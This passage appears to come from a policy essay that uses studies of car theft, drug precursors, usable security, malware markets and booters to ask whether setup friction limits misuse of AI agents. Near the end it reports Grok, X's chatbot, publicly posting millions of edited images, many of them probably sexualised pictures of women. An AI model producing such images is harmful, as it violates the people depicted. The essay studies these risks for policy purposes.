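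The immobiliser worked about as well on cars built ten years after it became standard as on those built in the first few years. At first, it was almost impossible to defeat. Around the end of that decade, thieves found a way to reprogram a car's electronics, but this took preparation and technical knowledge that most occasional offenders lacked. Van Ours and Vollaard had expected that putting the same device in every car might make it effective for less time, since all thieves would have the same problem to solve. But it also prevented thieves who wanted a new car from simply choosing one without the device.

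### When the instructions spread

The United States had no such rule, but most manufacturers fitted immobilisers anyway. *Hyundais, Kias are easy targets amid boom in vehicle thefts*, from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that by model year 2015 immobilisers were standard on 96% of other companies' models but only 26% of Hyundai's and Kia's. Anyone who knew a simple technique could start many of the Hyundais and Kias without immobilisers, no key needed. Few people seem to have known it for years, since insurance theft claims for the two makes stayed close to the national average until 2020, even though some of the vulnerable cars had been on the road since 2011.

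The technique first spread locally. In 2021 a loose group of teenagers in Milwaukee began filming themselves stealing these cars, and thefts of the two makes in the city rose by more than 2,500%. The videos became popular across the country in June 2022. Rollins (2024), in *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime*, estimated their effect by comparing monthly thefts of Kias and Hyundais with thefts of other cars in 60 big cities, before and after that month. Over the next 15 months, thefts of the two makes rose by over 600% relative to other cars, or about 64,000 cars in total.

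Two further results suggest that the videos were the cause. Cities whose residents had more Facebook friends in the Milwaukee area saw 55% more of these thefts than less connected cities. Men aged 18 to 25 also accounted for most of the growth in car theft arrests, although Rollins can't tell whether they saw more of the videos or were just more willing to take risks.

Thieves did not simply switch from other targets. Other kinds of crime did not fall in the more connected cities, and thefts of other makes rose slightly, perhaps because the police were overstretched. Tens of thousands of thefts therefore happened that otherwise wouldn't have. This means many people had not been stealing these cars only because they didn't know how.

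There are two reasons not to credit the whole increase to know-how. The videos made stealing a car easier, but they also made it a way to get attention, which raised what thieves expected to gain. And the weakness was already known before June 2022, so the videos mainly made the technique spread faster and further. In *Multi-Scale Spatio-Temporal Exploratory Analysis of Urban Vehicle Theft*, Jobanputra, Mohler and colleagues (2026) used 23 years of Los Angeles police records to show that the two makes' share of thefts started rising in 2020. It went from about 3% in 2015–2019 to about 21% in 2022. Rollins left Los Angeles, Denver and Milwaukee out of his comparison because the technique had already spread there, probably by word of mouth.

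Fortune (2023) reported that Hyundai worked with TikTok and other platforms to remove videos showing how to steal its cars, but that new ones kept appearing and more waves of thefts followed.

In February 2023 the two companies began offering a free software update that stops the car from starting without its key once the driver has locked it with the remote. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) compares 2023 and 2024 insurance claims for cars with and without the update. After adjusting for the model, the state, the driver's age and several other differences, theft claims were 46% lower for updated cars, and claims for theft of the whole vehicle were 52% lower. Owners who got the update may also have been more careful about where they parked, which may explain part of the gap.

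Claims for vandalism were 50% higher on updated cars. The institute suspects that thieves broke in, failed to start the engine and left a damaged car behind. Carrier Management (2024) reported that in an earlier round of the same research, there were nearly as many extra vandalism claims as thefts avoided, though each claim cost much less. Many would-be thieves, then, still made the attempt, but the obstacle reduced the harm they did.

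By December 2024, theft claims for the most vulnerable cars were about 70% below their mid-2023 peak. The update can't have directly caused the whole drop. About 40% of eligible cars had it, so a 46% reduction in their claims would lower the total by only about 18%. Even at 73%, the highest share in any state for Hyundais still insured, the direct reduction would be about a third. Claims also fell for cars without the update. The institute thinks thieves heard about the update and stopped trying. One of its researchers also told Carrier Management that claims would return to normal partly because "the fad gets stale."

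Hyundai and Kia thefts have not fallen back to their level before the videos. The two brands made up 21% of all American vehicle thefts in 2023, 16% in 2024 and 14% in 2025, when the Hyundai Elantra was still the country's most stolen model (Insurance Journal, 2026). Total vehicle thefts also fell, from more than a million in 2023 to 659,880 in 2025 (CollisionWeek, *U.S. Vehicle Thefts Hit Lowest Level in Decades, NICB Reports*, 2026). Together, these figures imply that more than 210,000 Hyundais and Kias were stolen in 2023 and about 92,000 in 2025. Jobanputra and colleagues cite a forecast that thefts of the vulnerable models in Los Angeles will stay elevated for at least two decades.

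### A market that repaired itself

Drug producers are probably the most determined people in these studies, and they have customers who will pay for a way around an obstacle. Methamphetamine use in the United States was growing when, in mid-1995, the government disrupted the supply of precursors, the chemicals used to make the drug. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price then tripled and purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines halved, admissions for treatment fell by 35%, and use of the drug among people under arrest fell by 55%.

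The immediate effect was larger than most others in this section, but it didn't last. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly recovered within eighteen. Even at its height, the shortage did not substantially reduce property or violent crime.

A decade later, American lawmakers tried something closer to a small hassle for buyers when they restricted sales of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, which small producers were using to make methamphetamine. In 2014 Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg compared states that introduced their restrictions at different times, and estimated that the number of illegal laboratories fell by 36%. They found no sign that people used less methamphetamine. The restrictions seem to have stopped many small producers while larger ones kept supplying their customers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian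 think tank that opposes drug prohibition, argues that production moved to Mexico, where traffickers developed more potent and efficient methods.

Closing home laboratories may still have been worthwhile, because they cause fires and poison people living nearby. But anyone who judged the policy by the number of laboratories would have wrongly concluded that it reduced drug use.

The price rise helps explain the quick recovery in 1995. Anyone who found a new source of ingredients could sell at up to three times the usual price until competitors caught up, so the obstacle created a reward for getting around it. Preventing joyriders from starting cars creates no such reward, because nobody makes a living by supplying joyrides.

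### How often crime moves elsewhere

These cases are examples of situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce crime by changing the circumstances in which it happens instead of the people who commit it. Better locks, fences and lighting are typical measures. Many offenders who find an easy target closed will give up instead of looking for a replacement, according to the European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), which responds to the usual objection that offenders will just go elsewhere. Sometimes crime also falls at places or targets that got no extra protection, which researchers call diffusion of benefits. The drop in claims for Hyundais and Kias without the software update looks like an example.

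In 2009 Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of such projects. Many looked for more than one kind of displacement, such as to nearby streets or to other types of crime, which gave 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%. Where the data allowed a comparison, less crime was usually displaced than prevented.

The 26% figure is a share of observations, not of prevented crimes, so an observation in which one burglary in a hundred was displaced could count the same as one in which fifty were. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and advises using the numbers only as a general guide. Evaluators can also miss displacement that they don't look for. A count of thefts in the next street, for example, would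 miss someone who stops breaking into cars and starts selling stolen bank details.

Displacement is also harder in the physical world than in software. A burglar who gives up on one neighbourhood has to travel to another and learn when its residents are out, while someone who gives up on installing one agent can download a different one within minutes. The finding that displacement is usually partial is good evidence that friction can work, but it probably understates how easily people can switch between programs.

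### What these cases suggest about agents

Obstacles seem to be more effective against people acting on impulse, but this holds less reliably than the famous examples suggest. The best support comes from the cheap Dutch cars. The evidence on gun homicides is much weaker, even though a wait of a few days delays people longer than most installations do. An evening of setup might therefore stop a fair number of people who want to harass someone on a whim, but have little effect on the rate of serious violence.

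If an obstacle makes people switch methods, how much harm it prevents depends on what they switch to. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* points out that if people move from a highly lethal method to a less lethal one, more of them survive, even if just as many make an attempt. Similarly, someone who can't install OpenClaw might sign up for a hosted agent instead. This displacement could still prevent a lot of harm, because the provider can refuse requests and close accounts, whereas switching to another open-source agent with a better installer would prevent almost none.

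Setup obstacles stop working sooner against people who misuse agents for profit. Spammers and fraudsters can use their income to pay for technical help, and if enough of them want an agent that works straight away, somebody can make money by selling them one. People acting on a grudge are a less profitable market, so they will mostly have to wait for someone to simplify the software for honest users.

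The spread of know-how matters most for setup friction, because installing an agent, like learning to steal a Kia, takes effort only once. A thief has to defeat an immobiliser on every car that has one, but once someone explains how to steal a Kia, every vulnerable Kia is easy to steal. In the inequality from the first section, an immobiliser adds to *c*, the effort each attempt takes, while ignorance adds to *F*, the effort a person makes once. A good tutorial or an installer can remove most of the effort of setting up an agent for everyone at once. The Kia case shows that such an obstacle can hold back many people for nearly a decade and then fail across a whole country in a few months.

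The Dutch results can also replace some of the invented percentages in the previous section. Suppose casual misusers respond as thieves of cheap cars did (a 50% fall), opportunistic ones like thieves of mid-range cars (28%), and determined ones like thieves of executive cars (15%). The year's harm would then fall by 22% if the friction lasted, and by 5.6% if it disappeared after three months. The effect on executive cars could easily have been zero, and using zero for determined misusers lowers the reductions to 12.6% and 3.1%. Matching thieves to misusers is crude. The results are also more likely to be too high than too low, because almost nobody could beat immobilisers in their first ten years, whereas anyone could get OpenClaw installed for $72.

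## What do usable-security studies and online barriers show?

Difficult software stops many ordinary people who are trying to use it, but professional attackers usually find another way within months. In one experiment, two-thirds of the participants couldn't send a properly encrypted email in 90 minutes. When Microsoft made it harder to run malicious code hidden in Office documents, attackers cut their use of such documents by about two-thirds and sent other kinds of files instead. Online barriers can also look more effective than they are, because many of the people who never get past them had little interest in what the barriers blocked.

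### Encrypting an email, by hand and by default

PGP is a program that encrypts email so that only the recipient can read it. Each user has a public key, which other people use to encrypt messages to that user, and a private key, which decrypts them. You therefore need someone's public key, not your own, to send them an encrypted message. By 1999 PGP had buttons and icons, and its makers advertised it as suitable for novices.

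Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, tested the encryption program PGP 5.0 on twelve experienced email users who couldn't explain the difference between public and private keys. Each participant played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary, signed and encrypted, to five colleagues. They had to generate a key pair, publish the public key, fetch the colleagues' public keys and encrypt the message with those. Participants had the manuals, and a researcher posing as the colleagues answered their emails.

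Four of the twelve succeeded. Seven at first encrypted the message with only their own public key, so the recipients couldn't read it. One created a new pair of keys for each colleague, and another never worked out how to encrypt anything. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to think the program had encrypted it automatically.

Two of the four who succeeded needed fairly explicit hints from the researcher. Four successes among only twelve participants are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 65%. The participants had also agreed to spend 90 minutes on the task, and Whitten and Tygar doubt that many would have kept using PGP in real life. BuzzFeed News describes a later test of a newer PGP program, Mailvelope, in which nine pairs of participants failed. One participant said that outside the laboratory they would have given up after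 five minutes and phoned the other person.

PGP was hard to use because people didn't understand its two keys, not because it took many steps. Whitten and Tygar considered the program simple for anyone who already understood them. Installing an agent can be hard in the same way, because someone who doesn't know what an API key is for can't tell whether a failure has anything to do with it. But a hint can be enough to get past this kind of obstacle. In the 1999 study a researcher gave the hints, and a beginner installing an agent today can get them by pasting the error message into a chatbot.

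In April 2016, WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for all of its roughly one billion users. The app creates and exchanges the keys itself, so users have nothing to set up. Many people who would have failed Whitten and Tygar's test now encrypt every message they send, often without knowing it.

The two cases aren't a controlled comparison, because people joined WhatsApp to talk to their friends, not to encrypt their messages. But agents could spread similarly, since people who would never have looked for one may find it in an app they already use.

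### Warnings that people click through

Web browsers show a full-page warning when a site appears on a list of dangerous sites, or when the browser can't confirm that it has reached the real site. The second kind, called a certificate warning, is often a false alarm caused by a badly configured site. Users can usually continue past either warning.

Laboratory studies had suggested that most people ignore these warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) checked this outside the laboratory, using records of more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw in May and June 2013.

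| Warning | Clicks needed to continue | Share of warnings that users clicked through |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, dangerous site | 1 | about 10% |
| Chrome, phishing site | 2 | 18% |
| Chrome, malware site | 2 | 23% |
| Firefox, certificate | 3 | 33% |
| Chrome, certificate | 1 | 70% |

Most people heeded most of the warnings, but the number of clicks doesn't explain why. Chrome required one more click than Firefox to reach a dangerous site, yet its users went ahead more often. Firefox required more clicks to pass a certificate warning, and its users went ahead less often, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that the clicks were responsible. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks, 84% also made the third. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, so someone who visited the same site with a faulty certificate nine times could count once in Firefox's figures and nine times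 in Chrome's.

Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see the warning, and that a couple of extra clicks rarely change that decision, though a more demanding obstacle might. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues are a little more positive about small hurdles. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, they report that steps such as hiding the option to continue raise the rate at which people turn back by 2–15%, depending on how complicated the step is.

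Their own redesign of Chrome's certificate warning had a larger effect. It gave the safe choice a bright blue button and put the risky one behind a link labelled "Advanced". After Google released it, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%. In surveys, people understood the new text hardly any better than the old one, so the layout probably accounts for most of the improvement. The layout adds a moment's effort to the risky choice, but users can also see from it which choice the browser's makers recommend.

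Warnings lose some of their effect when people see them often. In Akhawe and Felt's data, Chrome users clicked through the most common certificate error 82% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, a rarer error, the figures were 57% and 2.7 seconds. Fatigue could explain the difference, but users may also find an expired certificate more surprising because it often appears on a site that used to work. Anthony Vance and colleagues tested repetition directly in a 2018 study. Over three weeks of installing phone apps, people heeded permission warnings less and less, but the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

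Technically skilled people may also be harder to deter. Firefox users who ran the experimental version that updates daily clicked through 43% of certificate warnings, compared with 32% for users of the more stable test version. Akhawe and Felt found similar differences for some other warnings, but not all.

Warnings work differently from steps that take effort. In the threshold model, a warning barely changes the setup friction *f*, but it raises *c* by making people think that continuing will be worse for them than they had expected. Browser warnings can do this because the person reading them is the one in danger. A notice telling people not to use an agent for fraud gives a fraudster no such reason to stop, so the high success rates of browser warnings are a poor guide to how well it would work. A step that takes an hour delays the fraudster by an hour, whether or not the fraudster reads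 the explanation.

### Microsoft's block on macros

For years, criminals emailed Office documents containing malicious macros (small embedded programs) and persuaded the recipients to click a button that let the macros run. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. According to NCSC Ireland (2022), the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, the new notice instead had a "Learn More" button, which led to an explanation of the danger and instructions for unblocking the file. Unblocking took more effort than the old click, because users had to save the file and remove a mark showing that it came from the internet. Some operating systems similarly make people take extra steps to open an unverified app.

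Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reports that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. According to Computer Weekly, Proofpoint's count of campaigns using the main type of macro fell from just under 70 to just over 21.

Over the same period, the number of campaigns using container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. A container file, such as an ISO or RAR, holds other files. Windows marked the container as coming from the internet but not the document inside, so the new block didn't apply to that document. Attackers could also put a malicious program in the container and use no macros. Campaigns with shortcut files grew by 1,675%, and at least ten groups that Proofpoint tracked had started using them since February.

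Many attackers switched before the block was fully in place. Microsoft had announced a similar change for an older type of macro in October 2021, and both changes reached users gradually. The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* reports that Microsoft withdrew the newer block in July 2022, after customers complained, and restored it later that month. The 66% fall therefore partly reflects attackers preparing for a change that many of their victims didn't have yet. The size of the fall also depends on which months are compared, since one large criminal group caused a spike in use of the older type of macro in March.

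The same pattern appeared the following year with OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. In the first three months of 2023, IBM's security research team, X-Force, saw several criminal groups send large numbers of malicious OneNote attachments. It has seen very few since, and thinks this is probably because in April Microsoft began blocking dangerous files embedded in OneNote documents.

These figures count attacks, not victims, so we don't know how much harm the block prevented. The block may have prevented very little if people open malicious shortcuts as readily as they used to enable macros, but it could have prevented a lot if the new files look more suspicious or email filters catch them more easily.

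The block also had an advantage that difficult agent setup lacks, because the extra work fell on the recipients. They gained nothing by running the macro and could be put off by a few minutes of effort, and the attackers could only try to talk them through it. When an agent is hard to install, the person who wants to use it has to do the extra work, but that person has a reason to finish and can pay someone to help.

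### Getting past China's firewall

China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, including those of several major newspapers. People can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer outside the country. VPNs cost little, and when Chen and Yang ran the experiment described below, no Chinese law explicitly regulated their use. Even so, only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for a way around the firewall, according to an estimate that Chen and Yang cite.

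The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that China's Great Firewall works mainly through friction. Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes her view that small inconveniences make information harder to reach, and most people don't find it worth the extra effort. In her book *Censored*, Roberts argues that the gaps in the firewall serve the government's aims better than a perfect block would. People often don't resent a barrier they haven't noticed, and the South China Morning Post reports her finding that most Chinese internet users don't know the firewall exists. Those who get past it tend to be young, educated, fluent in English and interested in international politics.

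In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested whether friction was the main thing keeping people from foreign news. They studied about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing, set aside the 331 who already had a way around the firewall, and gave a random two-thirds of the others a free 18-month subscription to one of the best tools available for bypassing it. The tool took less than a minute to set up and then ran by itself.

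Among students who received the subscription and no further encouragement, only 55% activated it, despite repeated reminders. The hassle of activating an account can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and Yang offered other students a free video-streaming account in the same way, and 86% activated it within a week. About a quarter of the students who activated the tool for bypassing censorship then made little use of it, and fewer than 5% of the active users regularly read foreign news. So out of every 100 students with free access, about 40 kept using the tool and no more than two regularly read foreign news.

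Students who actively used the tool spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, including Google, YouTube and Facebook. Around three-quarters of the men used the tool at least once to view pornography, so fear of surveillance is less likely to explain why the students avoided the news.

Another group received the tool and four months of encouragement. Newsletters about foreign news sites made little difference, but small payments did. In the second half of the period, students could earn $2.50 by answering a quiz question whose answer was on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. Those who had activated the tool began spending an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site, and they kept visiting it after the payments stopped. When the free subscription ran out, about 23% of the encouraged group paid to renew it.

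These results seem to contradict Roberts, but they fit her account if most people have only a slight interest in foreign news. Even a one-minute setup will put off someone who barely wants the result. Removing the setup then changes little, because that person wouldn't have done much with the tool anyway. The fact that 97% of internet users don't pay for a way around the firewall therefore doesn't mean that friction is keeping them all from forbidden news. Similarly, we can't assume that everyone who doesn't misuse an agent would do so if installation were easier.

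The friction matters less when people suddenly have a strong reason to get past it. Roberts found that VPN downloads jumped after a chemical explosion in Tianjin in 2015, when people were looking for news about it. They also rose after the government blocked Instagram in September 2014. Many people who got a VPN to keep looking at pictures of pop stars soon moved on to banned websites and political material. The title of a later paper by Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, reports a similar effect from the pandemic.

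The Instagram case shows that a sudden block can prompt ordinary users to learn a workaround, which they can then use for other purposes. Similarly, if a company abruptly withdrew a popular hosted agent that refuses harmful requests, some of its customers might learn to run an open-source agent with an open-weight model instead.

### Age checks on pornography sites

A number of American states, beginning with Louisiana in January 2023, have required pornography sites to check that visitors are adults, for example by asking for government identification. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) uses Google search data to estimate the effects in the first 18 states. It compares each state with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of states without such a law, to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

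Lang and colleagues found that three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't had risen by 48.1%. Searches for VPNs, which can make a visitor appear to be in another state, also rose. George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a think tank in Washington, found that searches for "VPN" rose by 47% in the week the requirements began and stayed high for about 20 weeks.

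The first two percentages don't show how many people switched sites, because each is relative to that site's own starting number of searches. If the two sites had started with equal numbers, the other site's gain would have replaced about 94% of the compliant site's loss. If the compliant site had started with three times as many, the gain would have replaced only about 31%. People may also have moved to smaller sites, or found the compliant one through a VPN.

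Searches measure what people do only indirectly, although another version of the study, NYU CSMaP's *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, found that they closely track visits to these sites. Search data also can't distinguish an adult who doesn't want to upload a driving licence from a fourteen-year-old who doesn't have one. Nor does the fall in searches isolate how many people an identity check puts off, because Pornhub, the largest compliant site, responded in most of these states by blocking all visitors.

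Ford argues that a law like this should have to deter far more minors than adults. He calculates that it would need to deter more than 25 minors for every adult if the rights of adults count as much as preventing harm to minors. He thinks the laws fall well short, since surveys suggest that minors use VPNs more than adults do. The ratio depends on his assumptions, and VPN searches can't show whether the laws meet it. But his comparison is the right one for any barrier that honest people also have to pass.

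### Extra steps for ordinary users and for attackers

Steps that require understanding an unfamiliar concept, such as how PGP's two keys work, seem to stop ordinary users most often. Extra clicks stop far fewer people. Setup friction for agents has mostly come from unfamiliar concepts.

The Beijing experiment suggests that removing setup friction may not produce many casual misusers, if most of the people it has kept out have little interest in harming anyone. A bigger danger is that interest will grow suddenly, as it did with stealing Kias. A similar craze for using agents to harass people would spread much faster if everyone already had an agent on their phone.

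The macro block is the closest comparison for professional attackers, and it suggests that blocking one method will delay them for months at most if another is available. Ordinary users can similarly avoid age checks by moving to a site that ignores the rules. An identity check on one company's agent could likewise send customers to a competitor that doesn't require one, and the competitor's agent might also be more likely to help with a scam.

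## What happened when earlier abusable software was packaged for novices?

Packaging a harmful technique for novices can multiply its use within days. In the nine days after Elon Musk publicised a new image-editing feature on his social network, X, the site's chatbot posted 14 times as many images as in the nine days before. At least two in five were probably sexualised pictures of women. But harm doesn't always rise and fall with the number of users. After police seized dozens of websites that sold online attacks, most of the visitors never came back, yet the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. These two cases and two older ones are closer to the packaging of agents than car locks or pension forms are, because the technique was already public and the main change was how easy it was to use.

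### Firesheep and unencrypted cookies

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a cookie, a short string that the browser sends with every later request so the user doesn't have to keep typing a password. In 2010 many popular sites encrypted the password but not the cookie. Anyone on the same open Wi-Fi network could record the cookie, load it into their own browser and use the other person's account. Security researchers call this session hijacking, and one of them told Krebs on Security (2010) that people had been discussing it since at least 2003.

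Eric Butler and Ian Gallagher released Firesheep at a conference in San Diego on 24 October 2010 (Prince, 2010, *Firefox Firesheep Extension Exposes Dangers of Lack of Encryption*). The Firefox add-on collected these cookies and let the user log in to the accounts they belonged to. The software developer Simon Willison (2010) wrote that this had always been possible but now took only a couple of clicks. The packaging lag was about seven years, counting from the public discussion in 2003.

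Butler released Firesheep to put pressure on the websites. According to SC Magazine, he complained that the problem had been "talked about to death" while sites such as Facebook and Twitter still left most of each session unencrypted. People downloaded Firesheep more than 100,000 times in about a day. Facebook began offering encryption for the whole session in January 2011 and Twitter in March, but users had to turn it on themselves. Twitter made it the default in February 2012, and Facebook finished doing so in mid-2013. People who never changed their settings therefore waited 16 months after Firesheep's release for protection on Twitter and almost three years on Facebook. Firesheep may not be the only reason for these changes, since Facebook was also responding to the theft of Tunisian users' passwords in the winter of 2010–11.

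The number of downloads is a poor guide to how many accounts people hijacked. Many users were probably just curious or testing their own accounts, and a hijacker had to be on the same network as the victim. Encryption was an unusually good response because it stopped experts as well as novices. Krebs on Security also recommended browser add-ons that turned on encryption at sites that supported it, but those protected only the people who installed them.

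### Zeus and the trade in help

Zeus, a program for stealing banking logins, appeared on the criminal market in 2007. On an infected computer, it could record what the victim typed into a bank's website or add a PIN field to the page. The criminal had to write a configuration file that listed the websites to watch, the changes to make to each page and the place to send the stolen data. A program called a builder then turned these instructions into malware. The criminal still had to hide the malware from antivirus software, get it onto victims' computers and run a server to control it.

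For *Configuring Zeus* (2017), Hutchings and Clayton searched about 120 cybercrime forums that had been leaked or that police had seized or closed. They found 65 posts about configuring Zeus, written between 2008 and 2012. One beginner asked whether some entries were correct, got no reply, worked out the answer and posted it the next day for other "newbies". Another had infected a friend's computer but couldn't make it appear in the control panel. When this person asked for more help, another user complained that they had already helped and got nothing in return.

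Forum members also shared, sold, swapped and stole configuration files. Security researchers had released tools for decrypting the files to study the malware, and criminals used the same tools to copy each other's work. This copying may have limited the range of victims. Hutchings and Clayton cite an analysis of 11,000 configuration files in which criminals targeted an average of 601 web domains a month, only 119 of them new since the month before. New files were difficult to write, which could explain why so few domains were new, but criminals may also have kept returning to the most profitable banks to target.

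In 2011 somebody leaked the source code of one version of Zeus, which made the program free but not easy to use. One forum member built a version that infected a computer but, once again, didn't show up in the control panel. He or she suggested that members work on the problem together.

Shortly after the leak, a seller advertised Zeus already installed on a server. For $250, the buyer got a month's use, a finished configuration file and 1,000 infected computers. Each further month cost $50. Two years earlier, another seller had asked €3,500 for the builder, apparently with a configuration file included. The packaging lag was about four years. The posts don't show how many people bought subscriptions, and experienced criminals may not have needed to ask questions on these forums.

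No single response to Zeus ended the problem. In October 2010 Microsoft updated its free malware removal tool to detect Zeus, and the tool removed it from almost half a million computers in a month. Microsoft later obtained court orders to disrupt networks of infected computers, and police arrested several groups, including one in Britain that had stolen £2.8 million. A 2014 international operation against GameOver, a later variant of Zeus, worked only temporarily. Criminals had mostly stopped using the original Zeus by about 2012, but its leaked code was the basis for many successors.

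### Why sellers do the setup for their customers

The sale of help with Zeus was part of a wider change. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, explain that when criminals began selling hard-to-use tools, others began selling help configuring them. As the tools improved, it became more profitable to sell access and support together as a service, so customers no longer had to operate the tools themselves.

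A hypothetical example shows why it pays to offer novices a service. Suppose 100 skilled criminals would each pay $1,000 for a tool, while 5,000 novices would each pay $20 a month for a service that does the same thing. The tool would bring in $100,000 once, and the service would bring in $100,000 every month. If the seller had to spend three hours helping each novice install the tool, the work would take 15,000 hours and the novices would be unprofitable. Running one shared system for all of them might take a few hundred hours a month.

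*Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) describes a small number of people who work full-time renting out networks of infected computers to customers who need no technical skill. These providers advertise, maintain servers, answer complaints and launder the profits.

A service is also harder to copy than a program. According to *Crime is boring*, an earlier version of the same paper, people began renting out Zeus because the leak had made selling it unprofitable. Renting also suits customers, who pay less at the start and are less likely to end up with something that doesn't work. Companies that sell agents to honest customers have similar incentives to offer them as a service.

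But when criminals provide a service, thousands of customers may depend on one website and one way of paying, and police or payment companies can shut these down.

### Renting an attack

A denial-of-service attack floods a computer or website with so much traffic that it stops working for its users. Websites known as booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, so a customer needs only an account and a target. Teenagers have used them to disrupt online exams and to knock opponents out of games. According to Krebs on Security, American prosecutors say that one booter attracted more than two million registered users and launched 30 million attacks. Attack tools were circulating by the late 1990s, and researchers were studying commercial booters by 2013, so packaging the tools for novices probably took around a decade, though the lag is hard to date.

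*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used decoy servers to measure the effect of police action. Many booters send small requests to badly configured servers and forge the victim's address as the return address, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. The decoys looked like such servers and recorded the intended victims. The researchers modelled the number of attacks each week from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the season and the upward trend, and looked for unusual drops.

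| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its section for booters, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The longest effect came from closing the forum's booter section, which made booters harder to find and compare but didn't take any of them offline. The Webstresser seizure also seems to have provoked revenge attacks. Attacks on targets in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, were 146% higher than expected for four weeks. The researchers found the drops first and then matched them to events, so some matches could be coincidences.

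Making payment harder drove away many customers. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of one large booter's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, according to a study that Collier and colleagues cite. The booter probably remained profitable, and some of the other 89% may have gone elsewhere.

A warning also seems to have worked. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising. Many customers had believed booters were effectively legal, so the adverts may have worked as browser warnings do, by telling people about a risk to themselves.

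Police have since tried larger operations. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) covers two waves of domain seizures. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five of the 48 came back, after a median of 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized the domains of 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 came back, after a median of 42 hours.

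The first wave reduced attacks by 20–40%, but for at most about six weeks. That may overstate its effect, because attacks often dip around Christmas. The second wave had no clear effect. Police have continued the campaign, seizing another 53 domains in April 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Visitor numbers didn't recover along with the attacks. Vu and colleagues estimate that the booters that returned after the first wave had 80–90% fewer visits than before. Casual customers may have given up while the heaviest users carried on. In the spring of 2023, for example, one customer was largely responsible for about 500 automated requests a day to a booter that police had already seized. But the visitor counts don't cover brand-new booters, so some of the missing customers may have gone to those. About a quarter of visitors to the seized sites tried more than one of them, which suggests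 that many already knew of alternatives.

Vu and colleagues still think that limiting these attacks to skilled individuals would be a significant success. That would bring back the setup friction that booters removed.

### From face-swapping code to a reply on X

In late 2017 a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. Making one required machine-learning code, many pictures of the target and a computer with a powerful graphics card. About a year and a half later, in June 2019, an app called DeepNude began producing fake nudes from a single photo of a clothed woman. Websites and chat bots then offered similar fakes without any installation.

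Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that even with those services, abusers had to find a tool, upload a photo of the target, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere. Grok, the chatbot built into X, reduced this to one step. A user could reply to someone's photo with a request, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly in the same conversation.

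X launched the editing feature on 29 December 2025, according to The Independent. Interest rose sharply two days later, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December. The feature was already available at the end of the earlier period, so the increase was partly due to publicity, as with the videos about stealing Kias.

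One of the two main estimates of how many of the images were sexualised comes from Conger and colleagues. They ran 525,000 images through one AI model that detected women and another that detected sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

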